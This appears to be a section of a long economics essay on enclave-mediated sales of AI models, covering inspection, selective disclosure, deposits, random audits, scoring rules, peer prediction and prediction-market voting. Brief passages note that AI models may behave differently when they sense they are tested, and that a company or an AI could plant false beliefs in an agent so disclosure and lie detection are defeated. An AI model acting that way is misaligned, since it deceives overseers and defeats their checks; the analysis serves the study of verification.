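### Would inspection have revealed the elephant?

In the earlier forklift example, the buyer received the same object that passed the test, but it was an elephant. Stephenson and colleagues would avoid this by letting the buyer's agent inspect the object inside the enclave. This works well for an elephant, which anyone can recognize on sight. An AI model is a file of billions of numbers, and an agent can learn very little from reading them about how the model will handle, say, a German tax form, so it has to run the model. Inspection still helps because it lets the agent follow up, which a fixed list of questions doesn't. If the model gives a strange answer about one tax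 form, the agent can write twenty more questions about tax forms.

Secrecy also lets the test be more detailed. Warhead inspectors can check a list of attributes instead of using a reference. Yan and Glaser describe a Russian device that checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was below 0.1. A container of the right plutonium could pass without being a warhead. Hecla and Danagoulian explain that the attributes have to be broad to protect classified information, which makes the test easier to fool. An enclave eases this conflict for software because it can run a very specific test and release only "pass" or "fail".

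Even full inspection doesn't solve the problem completely. The agent looks for what the buyer told it to look for and what it can guess. If the buyer forgot to mention that the model must run on old computers, the agent may approve one that can't. A test also can't reveal some properties, such as how well the model will cope with a law that nobody has written yet. Stephenson and colleagues note that their results may need another look if agents make larger mistakes about more complex inventions. The enclave therefore reduces the problem, but how much depends mainly on how well the buyer knows and explains its needs.

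### Practice and selected results

A model can also pass because its training data included the test questions, a problem AI researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident, since many standard tests are all over the web. An enclave largely prevents it by keeping the buyer's questions secret.

Secret questions don't stop a seller from trying many times and reporting the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. A few favored companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one that scored highest. In a simulation with a starting score of 1,200, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points.

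Luck alone can raise the reported score substantially. Suppose a model can answer half of the questions a buyer might ask. On a test of 100 random questions, it will score 50 on average, typically varying by about 5 points either way. If the seller can take 20 such tests and show only the best, the expected score is about 59, even if every question is new.

*Attestable Audit* acknowledges that a developer could run many audits and disclose only the favorable ones. It recommends that customers specify which audit they require. This prevents the developer from choosing an easy audit, but the developer could still put 20 slightly different versions through the required one.

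The mediator can prevent this by doing things in the right order:

1. The seller gives the enclave the model, or commits to its hash.
2. The enclave draws questions at random from a secret pool supplied by the buyer.
3. It runs the test once, and that score counts.

The seller may have tested 20 versions of its model beforehand and brought the one that scored best. That does no harm, because the enclave tests this version on new questions, where luck on the earlier ones doesn't help. But whoever controls the machine could restart the enclave and test another model on the same encrypted questions. To prevent this, the buyer's own computer should release the key to the questions only once, for one particular model hash.

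### Results that the seller volunteers

The seller may offer other favorable results besides the agreed test. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies how this affects the test's credibility. Its main example is medicine, where companies register some drug trials in advance but can run more after a drug is approved and delay or hide the results. The paper cites a finding that only about 41 percent of 4,209 trials met a one-year deadline for reporting to the US drug regulator.

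In this model, neither side knows the truth at first. The sender runs one test in public. It can then run up to *t* more tests in private, a limit only the sender knows, and disclose whichever results it likes.

Suppose a model has a one in six chance of being good. The buyer takes three licenses if that chance is above two thirds, two if it is between one third and two thirds, and none if it is lower. The seller wants to sell as many licenses as possible, and its best public test for doing so passes every good model and 40 percent of the poor ones. Among 60 such models, 10 good ones and 20 poor ones pass. A model that passes therefore has a one in three chance of being good, just enough for the buyer to take two licenses. The seller sells 60 licenses, an average of one per model.

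Now suppose that half the time, the seller can also run a private test that reveals the quality for certain. The buyer knows that after a pass, the seller would disclose a good result and sell three licenses, but would hide a bad result. Of the 30 models that passed, 5 come with proof that they are good. Only 5 of the other 25 are good, so the chance that one of them is good drops to one in five and the buyer takes no licenses for them. By a formula that Dai and colleagues derive, the seller can now sell at most 0.875 licenses per model, so the option to run a secret test has cost it money.

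This happens because the buyer is uncertain about *t*. If the buyer knew that the seller could run at most three private tests, the seller could run three meaningless ones and disclose them all, proving that it had hidden nothing. Dai and colleagues show that the seller can then do as well as if it had promised to run no private tests. If the buyer is nearly certain of the number, there is an equilibrium in which the seller does almost as well.

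Uncertainty about *t* doesn't always do damage. Write *u*(*p*) for the seller's payoff when the buyer holds belief *p*, and *u*(θ) for its payoff when the buyer knows that the truth is θ. Dai and colleagues call the belief credible if

*u*(*p*) ≥ *u*(θ)

for every θ that the buyer still considers possible. The seller then has nothing to gain from proving more. They show that when all types of buyer information push in one direction, as in a sale where better news means more licenses, the seller can always get its full payoff if its best public test leads only to credible beliefs. In the example, a pass leads to two licenses while proof of quality leads to three, so the belief is not credible.

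An enclave can reveal how many tests were run if the tests can run only there, for instance because they need the buyer's secret questions. It can't count tests that a seller runs on its own computers, so the mediator should base the price on its own test and give little weight to anything the seller adds.

### Behavior that depends on being tested

An AI model may behave differently under test than in ordinary use, and recent models increasingly show signs of noticing when they are being tested. An enclave does not solve this problem, because a matching hash shows only that the buyer is getting the model that was tested, not that it will behave the same way in use. The enclave does let the buyer test the model on real confidential documents, so that the test resembles the work the model will do later. The buyer can also keep checking the model's answers after the sale.

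## How accurate must a check be?

No check described so far is perfect. A forged attestation, a borrowed balance or a lucky test score can each get a false claim past the mediator. An imperfect check can still keep a party honest if it catches lies often enough that lying isn't worth the risk. How accurate it must be depends on what the party would gain from a successful lie and lose if caught.

In the earlier example of selling an AI model, good models are worth 100 to the buyer and 60 to the seller, poor ones are worth 10 to the buyer and 0 to the seller, and the two kinds are equally common. With no check, the best mediator achieves an average gain of 15 out of a possible 25. Suppose the mediator tests any model the seller claims is good. A good model always passes, a poor one passes with probability *f*, and a model that fails is not sold.

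### Hiding the reports

If the buyer learns what the seller reported, the owner of a poor model can earn at most 10 by being honest, as before. By claiming to have a good one, it can expect at least 60*f*, since good models sell for 60 or more. Every model can sell only if

60*f* ≤ 10, or *f* ≤ 1/6

so the test has to catch five liars out of six.

A mediator that hides the reports can use a much less accurate test. Suppose it recommends a sale at 60 for every good model and for 80 percent of the poor ones, and a sale at 10 for the other poor ones. Out of 50 good and 50 poor models, 90 sell at 60. They are worth (50 × 100 + 40 × 10) / 90 = 60 on average, so the buyer is just willing to pay. The owner of a poor model expects 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 from honesty and 60*f* from lying, where *f* is the chance that the test misses the lie. Honesty is at least as profitable as lying even if the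 test misses five liars out of six (*f* = 5/6).

This is the limit for selling every model without deposits. A good model and a poor one are together worth 110 to the buyer. The good model's owner must receive at least 60, which leaves at most 50 to reward the poor model's owner for honesty.

The buyer gains nothing on average under this rule, because it pays 60 for models worth 60 and 10 for models worth 10. The owners of good models also break even, so the whole gain goes to the owners of poor ones. If the test improves to *f* = 1/2, an honest owner of a poor model needs only 30, and the buyer can keep 20 from each pair of models. Once *f* is below 5/6, improving the test creates no further trade, but it lets the buyer keep more of the gain.

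The buyer must also not learn which models the mediator tested. If the mediator tests only the models whose sellers claim quality, a delay or a computing bill would reveal the sellers' reports. The enclave can prevent this by running the test on every model and ignoring the results it doesn't need.

### Adding a deposit

Suppose the buyer learns the reports again, but a seller who claims quality must put down a deposit *D*, which it loses if the model fails. The owner of a poor model has no reason to lie if

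60*f* − (1 − *f*)*D* ≤ 10, or *D* ≥ (60*f* − 10) / (1 − *f*)

The table compares the two remedies:

| Chance that a false claim passes | Deposit needed if the buyer learns the reports | Largest average gain with hidden reports and no deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0 | 25 |
| 1/2 | 40 | 25 |
| 5/6 | 240 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 440 | 19.3 |
| 0.99 | 4,940 | 15.3 |
| 1 | No deposit is enough | 15 |

When *f* is above 5/6, a mediator that relies on hiding the reports has to leave some good models unsold. Repeating the earlier calculation with the test included shows that a good model sells with probability at most 1/(6*f* − 4).

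The two remedies work better together. With hidden reports, the owner of a poor model earns 50 by reporting honestly instead of 10, so the deposit needed at *f* = 0.9 falls from 440 to 40. The enclave would then have to take a deposit from every seller, because taking one from only some sellers would reveal their reports.

In theory, a large enough deposit can make up for almost any weakness in the check. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues proved in *Mechanism Design* (2012) that if every lie has some chance of being caught, however small, a designer can raise the amount a liar may lose until honesty is the best choice, whatever rule is used to choose outcomes.

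The designer has to know *f*, which depends on the liar as well as the test. A test that stops nine out of ten ordinary poor models may stop far fewer of those a seller has tuned to pass it, and none from a seller who can forge the attestation. A deposit of *D* is enough only while *f* is at most (10 + *D*)/(60 + *D*). A deposit of 40 is enough if *f* is 0.5 but not if it is 0.6, while a deposit of 100 is enough up to about 0.69.

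The calculation also assumes that a seller who fails the test gets nothing. But a failure shows that the model is poor, and both sides would then gain from a sale at 10 outside the enclave. If the seller is sure of that sale, lying without a deposit earns it 10 + 50*f*, which is more than honesty earns for any *f* above zero when the buyer learns the reports. The deposit must be exactly 10 larger to offset this. With hidden reports and no deposit, the limit on *f* falls from 5/6 to 4/5.

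Without a deposit, a seller whose model fails the check can also try other buyers until it passes, like the earlier seller who hired several inspectors.

### When honest sellers fail

Real tests also reject some good models. Suppose that a good model fails 5 percent of the time and a poor one passes half the time. The owner of a good model who fails keeps the model, worth 60 to it, but loses the deposit. At a price *P*, two conditions must hold:

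- The owner of a good model takes part: 0.95*P* + 0.05(60 − *D*) ≥ 60
- The owner of a poor model stays honest: 0.5*P* − 0.5*D* ≤ 10

The second condition gives *D* ≥ *P* − 20. Substituting the smallest such deposit into the first condition gives 0.9*P* ≥ 56, so the price must be at least about 62.2 and the deposit at least about 42.2. The extra 2.2 in the price compensates honest sellers for the risk of losing the deposit. The average gain from trade falls from 25 to 24 because one good model in twenty goes unsold.

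If the rule works, nobody lies, so every forfeited deposit comes from an honest seller. The buyer should not receive this money, because in the tests described earlier the buyer supplies the secret questions, and it could write questions that no model can answer in order to collect the deposit. The program could send the money to a charity instead, which would cost the two companies an average of about 1 per attempted sale.

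A deposit can make up for a weak test only to a point, because honest sellers sometimes fail the test too. If a poor model passes 90 percent of the time and a good one fails 5 percent of the time, the same two conditions require a price of 104 and a deposit of 836. The buyer would refuse that price, since a good model is worth only 100 to it. So if the buyer learns the reports, the mediator can no longer sell every good model that passes.

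### Checking at random

Tests cost money, so the mediator may prefer to run them only some of the time. A perfect test that it runs with probability *q* lets a false claim through with probability 1 − *q*. If the buyer learns the reports, the seller stays honest when

*q* ≥ 50 / (60 + *D*)

With no deposit, the mediator has to test five claims in six. With a deposit of 440, it has to test only one in ten, and with a deposit of 4,940, only one in a hundred.

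Economists usually trace this subject to Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), in which an investor can learn a firm's profit only through a costly but perfect audit. If audits can't be random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum unless its profit is low, in which case it defaults and an auditor checks. Townsend then showed that random audits can do better, because the threat of an audit keeps the firm honest with fewer audits. If there were no limit on the punishment, the designer could make the chance of an audit as small as they liked, but not zero, because the firm would then have nothing to fear.

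Random checks also reduce the harm to honest sellers. Suppose the mediator uses the test that poor models pass half the time and good ones fail 5 percent of the time, but runs it on only one claim in five. A false claim then gets through 90 percent of the time, but a good model fails only 1 percent of the time. The price is about 65 and the deposit about 484, which the buyer would accept. The test that required a price of 104 let through just as many false claims, but poor models failed it only twice as often as good ones. Under random checks, poor models fail ten times as often as good ones. A designer who can demand large deposits should therefore care more about this ratio than about how many liars the test catches.

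Checking only part of a report has a similar effect. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) studies AI agents that justify their proposals to each other. A validator audits each proposal with some probability, and in an audit it checks a few types of claim chosen at random from a fixed list. Suppose a proposal contains ten claims, one of them false, and the validator audits half of all proposals and checks two claims in each. Even if its checks are perfect, it finds the false claim only one time in ten (½ × 2/10). The penalty therefore has to be large enough to make up for the nine times in ten that the false claim goes undetected.

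Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, point out that a checker who expects everyone to be honest sees each check as wasted money. Such a checker will skip checks if possible, and once the parties expect this, they start lying. An enclave can remove this temptation because the attested program determines when to check. The parties should still pay for the check in advance, and the machine's owner must not be able to keep restarting the program until it randomly selects "no check".

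### Sellers who cannot post a deposit

A small company may own a good model but have no cash for a deposit. An insurer could pay the deposit, but this deters lying only if the seller still loses something when the model fails. Requiring the seller to repay the insurer would do little to deter a company with no assets.

Such a seller could take several tests instead. If the errors are independent, a poor model that passes each test half the time passes all three tests 1/8 of the time, which is below the limit of 1/6, so no deposit is needed even if the buyer learns the reports. But good models that fail each test 5 percent of the time fail at least one of the three about 14 percent of the time, and the average gain falls to about 22. With hidden reports, one test is enough and the gain is 24. The buyer would still prefer three tests, because it would keep about 17 on average instead of 9.

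A third option is to give honest parties more, so that they have less to gain from lying. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) studies people who each want the highest score they can get. It finds that someone who claims a score *t* must face a check with a probability of at least

(*t* − γ) / (*t* + ξ)

where γ is the score that anyone can have without a check and ξ is the penalty for lying. This is the formula for *q* above, with 60 for *t*, 10 for γ and *D* for ξ. When liars can lose only what they claimed, no rule can give everyone exactly the right score without checking everyone. Allowing small errors helps a good deal. In a tax example, capping the top rate at 25 percent makes it enough to audit 14.6 percent of people.

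Sometimes the parties can't pay each other. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers a funder that has one grant to give and can learn an applicant's true value only by paying for a check. The best rule picks one favored applicant in advance. If every other applicant reports a value below a threshold, the favored applicant wins without a check. Otherwise, the funder checks whoever reported the highest value, and that applicant wins if the report was true.

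The threshold *v*\* solves

E[*v*] = E[max(*v*, *v*\*)] − *c*

where *v* is the favored applicant's value and *c* is the cost of a check. Suppose there are two applicants, and each could be worth anything from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood. If a check costs 2, the threshold is 20. If it costs 8, the threshold rises to 40 and the funder makes fewer checks.

This rule depends on perfect checks. An unfavored applicant with a value below the threshold gets nothing for being honest, so it would lie if it had any chance of passing the check. The mediator in the AI sale avoids this problem by paying the owners of poor models for honesty. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, find a similar solution for a prize with many applicants, where the winner faces only a limited penalty for a false claim. The best rule shortlists everyone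 above a threshold and some of those below it, then picks the winner at random from the shortlist. Applicants with low values can then win honestly, so they have something to lose by lying.

When the check comes after the deal, the winner has already had the benefit, as *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) notes, so penalties are often limited. A mediator that can't take deposits should therefore run the check before it releases the payment.

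### Tests that catch some lies better than others

With more than two types, *f* depends on which type is posing as which. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied the extreme case in which each lie either always works or is impossible. They found that the revelation principle can then fail, as in the earlier example of the bonus for models worth 40 or 70, where the mediator has to reward an exaggeration. The principle holds if, whenever type A can pass for B and B can pass for C, A can also pass for C.

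*Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) restores the principle without this condition by separating what a party says from the evidence it must show. In the bonus example, the owner of the model worth 40 truthfully says "40", and the rule then requires it to produce the evidence for 70. It can do this, but the owner of the model worth 10 cannot.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, extend this idea to tests that liars sometimes pass. The party reports its type, and the mediator then chooses which test to give. If honest parties always pass the test for their own type, using that test loses nothing when, for any three types,

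P(A passes as B) × P(B passes as C) ≤ P(A passes as C)

For example, if a poor model passes as average half the time and an average one passes as good half the time, a poor model must pass as good at least a quarter of the time. If it does so less often, the mediator may do better by giving some honest sellers a test meant for another type, as in the bonus example.

Ball and Kattwinkel also work out what happens when small lies are harder to catch than large ones. Suppose a seller with no costs faces buyers whose values for its product are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each buyer reports its value and takes a test that may catch an understatement. A buyer that fails can walk away without paying, so there are no deposits. The chance of passing falls exponentially with the size of the understatement, from 82 percent for an understatement of 10 to 37 percent for one of 50. With no test, the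 seller's best price is 50, which earns an average of 25 per buyer. With the test, their formulas imply that the seller should sell to every buyer with a value above about 36, at prices that rise from 36 to 64. It would then earn about 30 per buyer, compared with 50 if it could see each buyer's value.

This test helps because it catches even small lies some of the time. Caragiannis and colleagues show that a check that catches every large lie but no small ones can be useless. Their example is voting. A classic theorem shows that with three or more possible winners, the only voting rule that never rewards lying is to let one voter decide. The theorem still holds when voters can lie only by swapping two neighboring candidates in their rankings.

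## What can be done about claims that nothing can check?

Deposits and random checks work only if some test catches at least a few lies. No test can show the highest price a buyer would pay, or whether a seller intends to maintain its model next year. Economists have found several ways to get honest answers anyway, but each works only for certain kinds of claims.

### Prices that a report cannot move

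Suppose several companies want an exclusive license for an AI model, and each privately knows what the license is worth to it. In a second-price auction, each tells the mediator the most it would pay. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

A company that values the license at 80 can't do better than bidding 80, because its own bid affects only whether it wins, and the other bids set the price. If the best rival bid is 60, any higher bid wins at a price of 60, and a lower one misses a gain of 20. If the best rival bid is 90, the company could win only by bidding more than 90, and would then lose 10.

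Enclaves suit this auction well. A human auctioneer who saw the bid of 80 could invent a rival bid of 79 and charge 79 instead of 60. Attested code can prevent this. The seller can still bid under a false name before it knows the other bids, though, and the bidders can agree to bid low. The auction also gives the seller no incentive to state its true minimum price. If the buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a seller with no other use for the license does best by claiming that it won't sell below 50, so the license sometimes goes unsold.

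With one buyer and one seller, a similar rule makes both honest. The mediator arranges a sale whenever the buyer's reported value is higher than the seller's. It charges the buyer the seller's value and pays the seller the buyer's value, so neither party's report affects its own price. If the seller reports 20 and the buyer reports 100, the buyer pays 20, the seller receives 100, and an outsider has to supply the other 80. Each party is honest because it gets the whole gain from the trade, but both can't get the whole gain without outside money. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, such a subsidy is unavoidable if every worthwhile trade is to happen.

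Few outsiders would want to pay the subsidy, because the two parties could agree in advance that the seller will report 0 and the buyer 1,000. The buyer then pays nothing, the seller receives 1,000, and they share the money. The enclave cannot distinguish this from a very valuable trade.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some claims that nobody can check today are easy to check later. In the earlier sale of an AI model that may be good or poor, the buyer could pay nothing in advance and a royalty of 80 percent of the value it gets from the model. The owner of a good model would then earn 80 and the owner of a poor one 8, whatever they say about quality. Both owners would earn more than their models are worth to them (60 and 0), so both would sell, and the average gain would be the full 25 without any test.

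The royalty gives a reason to lie to the buyer instead, who pays less by understating what the model earned. That is often an improvement, because revenue leaves records that an enclave can fetch. But a high royalty also discourages the buyer from making good use of the model. Suppose that spending 30 on staff training would add 100 to the model's value, but the buyer would keep only 20 of that 100. The buyer wouldn't pay for the training, because it would lose 10 by doing so.

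The choice of payment rule matters when the parties know little about each other. *Distributionally Robust Contract Design with Deferred Inspection* (2025) studies a principal who wants to maximize its worst-case revenue. If the principal knows only the average of the other side's value, one of the best contracts has a linear payment rule.

Warranties also rely on evidence that arrives after the sale. Suppose a good model breaks down within a year 10 percent of the time and a poor one 60 percent of the time. A warranty that pays the buyer 100 after a breakdown costs the owner of a good model 10 on average and the owner of a poor one 60. If buyers will pay 40 more for a model with a warranty, only the owner of a good one wants to offer it. The warranty works like a deposit that the seller forfeits if the model fails a test, and the test is a year of ordinary use. The seller may be bankrupt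 by the time the model breaks, so the mediator should hold the money. The buyer may also break the model on purpose.

Delayed payment also handles claims about intentions. If the mediator releases part of the price after each update, it doesn't have to verify that the seller means to maintain the model, though it does need a way to tell a real update from an empty one.

For forecasts, the usual tool is a proper scoring rule, which pays forecasters so that they expect to earn the most by stating the probability they really believe. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give several, including the quadratic rule:

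score = 2*q*(what happened) − Σ *q*(*x*)²

where *q*(*x*) is the stated probability of outcome *x* and the sum covers all outcomes. Suppose the seller believes there is a 70 percent chance that a regulator will approve its model by June. It can expect these scores:

| Stated chance | Score if approved | Score if not approved | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
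| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

An honest forecast has the highest expected score, and misstating the chance by δ lowers that score by 2δ². A seller that cares only about its score will therefore be honest, but the seller may also care about the sale price. Suppose the mediator pays $625,000 for each unit of score, and the buyer pays $2,500 more for the model for every percentage point in the forecast. Overstating the chance by 20 points brings in $50,000 and costs $50,000 in expected score, so the seller breaks even. Overstating it by 10 points brings in $25,000 and costs only $12,500. This is the largest net gain available, so a seller that believes the chance is 70 percent will say 80 percent.

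Higher stakes reduce the exaggeration but never eliminate it, because the penalty for a very small lie is almost zero. The buyer can subtract the ten points of exaggeration if it knows exactly what the seller stands to gain. Making part of the price payable only if the regulator approves the model is simpler and removes the need for the forecast.

Miller and colleagues point out that an outcome may come too late to motivate anyone. For some claims, the outcome never comes. If a buyer says it won't pay more than 70 and the deal falls through, nobody learns whether it would have paid 90.

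### Rationing claims over many deals

A company that makes many similar deals can be held to a budget of claims. Suppose a seller's value for each license is equally likely to be 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, and the buyer's is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. The mediator arranges a sale whenever the buyer's reported value is higher than the seller's, at a price halfway between the two. In a single deal with an honest buyer, a seller with a value of 10 gains 25 on average by reporting 10 and 33 by claiming 50.

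Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, require each party's reports to match the frequencies that the mediator expects. Over 100 deals, the seller must report each of its five values exactly 20 times. If it reports 50 for a license worth 10 to it, it will have to report 10 for another license that is worth 50. The seller gains 33 on the first license, compared with 25 if it had been honest. The second license sells at an average price of 35, for a loss of 15, when an honest report would have gained 9. Over the two deals, the seller makes 18 by lying and 34 by being honest.

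This works for any rule that is efficient on average, meaning no other rule would make one party better off without hurting another. A party that swaps two of its reports leaves their overall frequencies unchanged, so the others can expect the same results as before. If the party gained from the swap, the mediator could have built the swap into its rule and helped that party at nobody's expense, so the original rule would not have been efficient. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of linked deals grows, the results approach what the mediator could achieve if it knew everyone's values. No outside subsidy is needed. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit still holds for each deal on its own, but the loss it causes can become negligible across a long series.

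Some lies remain because the real values rarely match the quota exactly. A seller with 26 licenses worth 10 to it and only 14 worth 90 would have to misreport a few. The share of deals affected shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of deals. *A note on linked bargaining* gives a refined version for buyers and sellers in which the loss shrinks exponentially.

One forced lie can also lead to others. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the original theorem on this point. Suppose a party must report A, B and C once each, but its true types are A, A and B. It could meet the quota with one lie by reporting A, C, B. But if being treated as C when its true type is A would hurt it badly, it prefers to report A, B, C, which contains two lies. With *n* types, a party may lie up to *n* − 1 times as often as the quota requires.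 The share of lies still falls to zero as the number of deals grows.

*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) calculates how many errors quotas cause in realistic cases. If a doctor has to prescribe three drugs to 200 patients in fixed proportions, at most 10 percent of the patients get the wrong drug on average. Setting the quota for one drug a percentage point too low causes errors for less than 2 percent of patients, however many there are. A mediator that only roughly knows how often high values occur can therefore still use quotas, though a badly wrong estimate would cause many errors.

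An enclave could carry the tally from one deal to the next without showing it to the other side. Its program would need protection against a machine owner who restores an old copy of the tally, which would give a party back the claims it had used up. A company could also get a fresh quota by trading under a new name.

Each party also has to accept or refuse the whole series. If it could drop out of individual deals after seeing the results, it could lie and then escape the deals in which the lie hurt it. When the deals are spread over years, the parties value the later ones less, which limits how many the mediator can usefully link. Two companies that expect to make only one large deal can't use the method.

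### Comparing reports with those of other people

The mediator may be able to ask others who have seen the same thing. For example, before trusting a seller's promise of good support, it could ask the seller's earlier customers and compare their opinions, though it can't check those either.

Paying customers to agree with each other doesn't work. Miller and colleagues show why with a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A customer has a good experience 85 percent of the time if quality is high and 45 percent of the time if it is low. A customer who has had a bad experience should therefore think there is a 54 percent chance that the next customer had a good one, so she would say "good" to match.

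In peer prediction, the mediator treats her report as a forecast of another customer's report and scores that forecast. If she says "bad", the mediator works out the 54 percent itself. If she says "good", it uses 71 percent. With a logarithmic rule, her score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other customer's actual report. After a bad experience, she can expect

- ln(0.54) × 0.54 + ln(0.46) × 0.46 = −0.69 from saying "bad"
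- ln(0.71) × 0.54 + ln(0.29) × 0.46 = −0.75 from saying "good"

so she does better by being honest, provided the other customer is honest too. The mediator can add a constant to turn these penalties into payments.

That proviso is the weak point. If everyone always says "good", each customer scores ln(0.71) = −0.34, while honest customers average about −0.63. No customer gains by deviating alone, since a lone report of "bad" would score −0.62. Customers therefore score higher with reports that give the mediator no information. Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms* suggests that one participant known to be scrupulously honest can be enough to make the others expect honesty. That is less convincing when the seller is paying the customers to say "good".

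Later designs make such uninformative answers unprofitable. One family, which *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) describes as promising, pays people for the mutual information between their reports, which measures how much one set of answers reveals about another. Someone who gives the same answer about every product reveals nothing and earns nothing. But customers could still earn a great deal by agreeing to say "good" about every product whose name starts with a letter from A to M and "bad" about the rest, because each customer's answers would perfectly predict the others'.

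Occasionally comparing claims with the truth helps more. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) cites a finding that even a small chance of such a comparison can keep people honest when gathering information takes effort. The same work raises a problem that honesty doesn't solve, which is that small-business owners may put their effort into impressing the neighbors who assess which businesses deserve support. Similarly, a seller could give excellent support to the customers it expects the mediator to ask.

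Peer prediction is little use for checking a buyer's claim about the most it would pay. The method relies on a statistical link between what one person knows and what another reports. Without that link, a person does at least as well by always giving the same answer as by telling the truth (*Theorist Toolbox*, 2026). Other buyers' values may be loosely related to this buyer's, but those buyers may be its competitors.

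### Voting on the facts

Some blockchain systems settle questions of fact by a vote. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit when a bet ends. If others dispute the answer, holders of a cryptocurrency token vote, and those who own more tokens get more votes. Voters on the winning side earn a reward and the others lose a little.

This pays people for agreeing, which Miller and colleagues warned against. A voter who thinks the answer is "yes" but expects "no" to win should vote "no". The voters may also have bet on the outcome.

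In a 2026 case, Polymarket settled a bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any. It settled the bet as "no", and two investors sued, arguing that Strategy had reported a sale of 32 bitcoins in an official filing, according to Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026). The filing is a public record, so a program could have fetched it and read the number, but the parties might still have disagreed about whether the sale met the terms of the bet. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation.

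A larger dispute arose in June 2026 over a $345 million bet on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent" end to hostilities. The two countries announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and the token holders had to decide whether that counted as permanent. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine of them controlled half the votes. With so much money at stake and so few people to persuade, a bribe could be well worth its cost.

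A vote makes most sense for public events that need some judgment. It doesn't suit most of what parties tell an enclave, because voters can't judge evidence they aren't allowed to see. Two companies that expect to argue over a word like "permanent" would do better to name an arbitrator in advance and let the enclave show the evidence only to that person.

### Can a mediator read an AI agent's preferences?

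When an AI agent negotiates for a buyer, the highest price it would pay may be in a file rather than in a person's head. The buyer could give the enclave the agent's parameters and instructions, and the mediator could read the limit there. The mediator could also run a thousand copies of the agent, offer each a different price, and see which ones accept. If the agent accepts every price up to 70 and none above, its limit is 70. The mediator could then test the buyer's preference as it would test a program, and the enclave would keep the answer from the seller.

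The mediator could test the agent to learn, for example, whether it tends to keep promises or accepts a worse deal under time pressure. The mediator could also check a hash to make sure that the agent it tested is the one that bargains.

But the buyer writes the instructions. A company that would pay 100 can tell its agent that the limit is 70, or that a rival has offered a similar model for 70. The agent then bargains from a false belief. Every test of the agent gives 70, and even a perfect method for detecting lies in a model's internals would find none. If the instructions look suspicious, the company can train the belief into the model instead.

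In game theory terms, the company's type is 100 and the agent is its report. Choosing what the agent believes is the same as choosing what to tell the mediator, so the earlier limits on bargaining still apply. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem does not remove them, because it assumes that the disclosed type is the real one. An AI system acting on its own behalf could get around disclosure in the same way, by training a copy with more convenient beliefs and sending the copy instead.

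Disclosure does prevent one kind of cheating, the double deviation described earlier. An agent that can act only through the attested program can't report one limit and then behave as if it had another. The company can still get around this by rejecting the result and sending a second agent with a higher limit, unless the seller refuses to deal with the company again.

Some apparent preferences rest on facts that the mediator may be able to check, so it can also ask why the agent's limit is 70. If the reason is a rival's offer, the rival may have signed it, and the mediator can check the signature. If the reason is the company's budget, the mediator may be able to fetch the accounts. However, a company with several reasons for its limit will show only those that keep it low.

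False beliefs do a company the most harm when the agent that holds them also does other work. Suppose a company uses one purchasing agent for everything it buys, and the mediator tests that agent at an unannounced time, as the warhead inspectors would do at a missile base. If the company had taught the agent that AI models are never worth more than 70, the agent would fail to buy other models that the company wanted. An agent built for a single negotiation has no other work for false beliefs to harm, so its beliefs show little more than what the company chose to tell it.
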